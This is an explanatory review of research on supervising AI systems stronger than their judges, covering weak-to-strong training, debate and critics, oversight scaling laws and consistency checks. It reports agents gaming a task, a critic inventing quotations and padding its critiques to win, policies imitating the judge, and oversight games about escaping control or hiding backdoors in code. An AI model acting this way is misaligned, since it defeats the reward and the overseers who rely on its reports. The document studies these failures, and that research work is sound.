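A performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0 means the strong model only equals its weak supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it performs as well as it would if trained on true labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was a model at the level of GPT-2. An extra training term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80 per cent. Results were poor for reward modelling, the task most like judging open-ended work.

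Burns and colleagues give two reasons why supervising superhuman models may be harder than their experiments suggest. A superhuman model will probably be good at predicting human errors, which would make it easier for the model to imitate those errors. Their strong models were also pretrained on many examples of human-level work, but no such examples exist for superhuman work. A theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), identifies the weak supervisor's accuracy and calibration as major limits and warns that too much training makes the strong model fit its supervisor's errors.

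Later work tries to discard the wrong labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a weak model's answer was correct, using the model's internal activations. They trained the network on one labelled set of multiple-choice questions, then used it to choose which of the weak model's answers to keep on other sets. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks.

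| | OLMo2-13B, taught by a 1B model | Qwen3-14B, taught by a 0.6B model |
|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 43.1% | 52.6% |
| Student before training | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Student trained on randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Student trained on trusted weak labels | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Student trained on true labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

For the small Qwen teacher, about 98 per cent of the selected labels were right. The method therefore finds questions that the weak teacher can answer and relies on the student to generalize from them. Training the network requires true labels from a similar task. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that the method worked less well when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

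Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to have AI find better methods. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on choosing the better of two chat answers. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working 800 hours in total, reached 0.97. Their best method also reached 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. However, one of their methods did not significantly improve results when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.

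The Claude agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a technical report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, could submit predictions as often as they liked and have them scored against the true labels. Supervisors of superhuman work would lack this advantage. Some agents also gamed the task. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. The researchers could disqualify such entries because they understood how the methods worked.

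### Critics and debates

Another approach is to help the judge. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. The hope is that false claims are easier to expose than to defend.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 human judgements on scientific and technological topics that few people know well. People chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single AI adviser, which argued for one of the statements whether or not it was true, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

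The debate group started below the 50 per cent that guessing would give, so it would probably have improved somewhat just by reconsidering. With five experiments and about 100 judgements in each, the nine-point difference in final accuracy between debate and the single adviser could be due to chance. But *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. Among people who started with mainstream views, debate raised accuracy from 64.2 to 71.1 per cent, while a single adviser lowered it from 63.4 to 55.9.

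Results for AI judges were mixed. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0, though that drop could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges brought no significant improvement. In panels of similar judges, correct minorities gave up their answers more often than incorrect ones.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a condition that predicts when debate helps. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and another copy of the model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1 compared with hearing only from the proposer. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions.

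| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems the proposer solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Change with critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

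The critic helped when it was clearly better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the last two pairs, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judges checked much less themselves once a critic took part. Most of the benefit came from a single critique, and further rebuttals added almost nothing.

Gemini 3 Flash is an encouraging case because it solved only one problem in eight but judged solutions much better with help. But these problems have definite answers, and a critic can point to a specific mismatch in a grid or an input on which a program fails. Five pairs of models are also too few to establish a general rule.

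### Training against a critic

A critic that helps a judge at first may stop helping if the policy can learn to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues tested this by training a model about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems. The judge throughout was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved only 66.7 per cent of the test problems itself.

The policy alternated between writing solutions and criticizing them. Its reward for writing a solution was $r$, the share of eight judge verdicts in the solution's favour. Its reward for criticizing a solution was $1-r$.

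| Training reward | Highest accuracy reached |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The judge therefore helped train a policy that was better at the task than the judge itself. The critic recovered about 45 per cent of the difference between the judge's reward and the true answers. It helped most later in training, when it kept accuracy near its peak. Without it, the policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about nine outputs in ten contained comments that imitated the judge or the critic.

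The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote ever longer critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solutions it was criticizing. Allowing the policy to respond offset some of the judge's weakness.

Kenton and colleagues also had the judge compare two solutions to the same problem. The policy exploited this reward even faster than the reward for a single solution, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. So a relative judgement can be less reliable than an absolute one, even when neither has reached its maximum.

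### Oversight across a widening gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the chance of successful oversight changes as the supervised model gets stronger. It uses the Elo scale from chess, which is the Bradley–Terry model in different units. A 400-point lead gives odds of 10 to 1, or a 91 per cent chance of winning.

Engels and colleagues had models play four games in which one side tried to escape oversight and the other tried to prevent it. For each game, they related skill in both roles to the models' general ratings, which came from people's votes on chatbot answers. They then estimated the overseer's chance of success against a model rated 400 points higher.

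| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7 per cent is far above the other games' results but hardly better than no oversight, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

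These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Suppose an overseer beats an equally capable opponent 91 per cent of the time, and both sides' skill rises one point for each point of general rating. The overseer then has a 50 per cent chance of successfully overseeing a model 400 points stronger. With one model halfway between them, each step succeeds 76 per cent of the time and both succeed 58 per cent of the time. With two evenly spaced intermediate models, each step succeeds 82 per cent of the time, but all three succeed only 56 per cent of the time.

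Adding intermediate models helps up to a point, after which the extra chances of failure outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps. Unlike a small error in linking test scales, a single failure in a chain of overseers can make every later supervisor untrustworthy. Engels and colleagues warn that their games are simplified and that the models were only playing a role, so the success rates are better evidence that oversight gets harder as the gap widens than predictions of how a real system would fare.

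### Consistency checks

A judge who doesn't know the right answer can sometimes prove that a model is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) looks for questions whose right answers must be related in a way that people can verify. For example, if a model gives a 30 per cent chance that a law will pass by 2028 and a 20 per cent chance that it will pass by 2030, a judge can tell that at least one forecast is wrong without knowing whether the law will pass.

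Consistency can also serve as a training signal. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) searched for labels that a model could predict from one another and that were logically consistent, then trained the model on them. One task was to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right 60 per cent of the time. The model trained on its own labels was right 80 per cent of the time, the same as when it was trained on true labels.

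The people's labels in that task were perfectly consistent, which shows the method's weakness, because consistency rules out some errors but a judge can still be consistently wrong. The search can also settle on a different idea from the one the developer intended. When Wen and colleagues secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance, because the model had no indication that mentioning the sun was what made a poem good.

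In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested unsupervised elicitation methods on three kinds of harder data: sets with features more noticeable than truth, sets with unequal numbers of true and false statements, and sets that included questions without a well-defined answer. No method worked reliably on any of the three, and combining methods helped only partly. Questions about strategy or research are likely to have all three problems.

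### Checks that hold beyond human skill

Some criteria remain reliable however good the work becomes. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the next day. People had to check that the short statement at the end was the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody had to read the 17 million lines.

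Lean's check also has a criterion ceiling. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Michael Rubinstein, 2026) describes computer checks that also confirmed a later version with 76,000 lines. A mathematician would probably prefer the shorter proof, and might care even more about which one explains why the result is true, but a reward for passing the check would be the same for both.

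In medicine, a doctor and an AI can both be scored against a confirmed diagnosis. Microsoft AI (2026), in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, compared its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases, the AI was right 83 per cent of the time and the physicians 36 per cent. Even if the AI's score were higher than every physician's, it could still rise by 17 points.

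An answer key that people have to work out is less dependable. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and the model got 49 right. Several of its answers were first marked wrong, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions. If three of 50 answers in a key are wrong, a perfect model scores 94 per cent, and training on that key penalizes its correct answers to those three problems. People can at least correct the key for calculations, because an expert can check a particular step once someone has pointed it out.

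### Strategy and alignment research

A company's five-year strategy can't be checked against anything like Lean or a confirmed diagnosis. The result arrives years later, depends partly on luck, and doesn't show how another strategy would have done. AI safety researchers have a similar problem when they need to know whether a method will work on models that don't exist yet. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision for its automated researchers because it has a single numerical score, and says that most alignment problems are much less neat. It expects the difficulty to shift from thinking of ideas to evaluating them.

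A judge can still reliably check some parts of such work. It can verify a strategy's arithmetic, rerun an experiment, and compare a forecast with what happens. These checks filter out some bad work but don't show whether the strategy is wise or the experiment answers the right question.

For the remaining judgements, a developer can at least measure the judge. One way is to plant a serious error in a copy of each of 100 good reports and ask the judge to choose between the original and the copy. If the judge picks the original in 73 of the 100 pairs, it can clearly detect errors of that kind, whereas a score of 52 is indistinguishable from guessing. Pairs with the same content but different lengths or tones can reveal the judge's bias for polish.

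Planted errors may be easier to find than the ones a trained model makes. In their 2024 study of human approval, Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from a model's internal activations. The method was almost perfect on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but hardly better than guessing on the model trained with the two simplest tests. A judge that catches planted errors may therefore still miss the policy's own errors.

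The result is clearer when a judge fails even the planted test. If it chooses between the best reports no better than chance, a developer can flatten the reward at that level, as with other unreliable scores, or stop training on it. Newer reference models and more comparisons won't help until the judge has a better critic, more information or a part of the work it can check.
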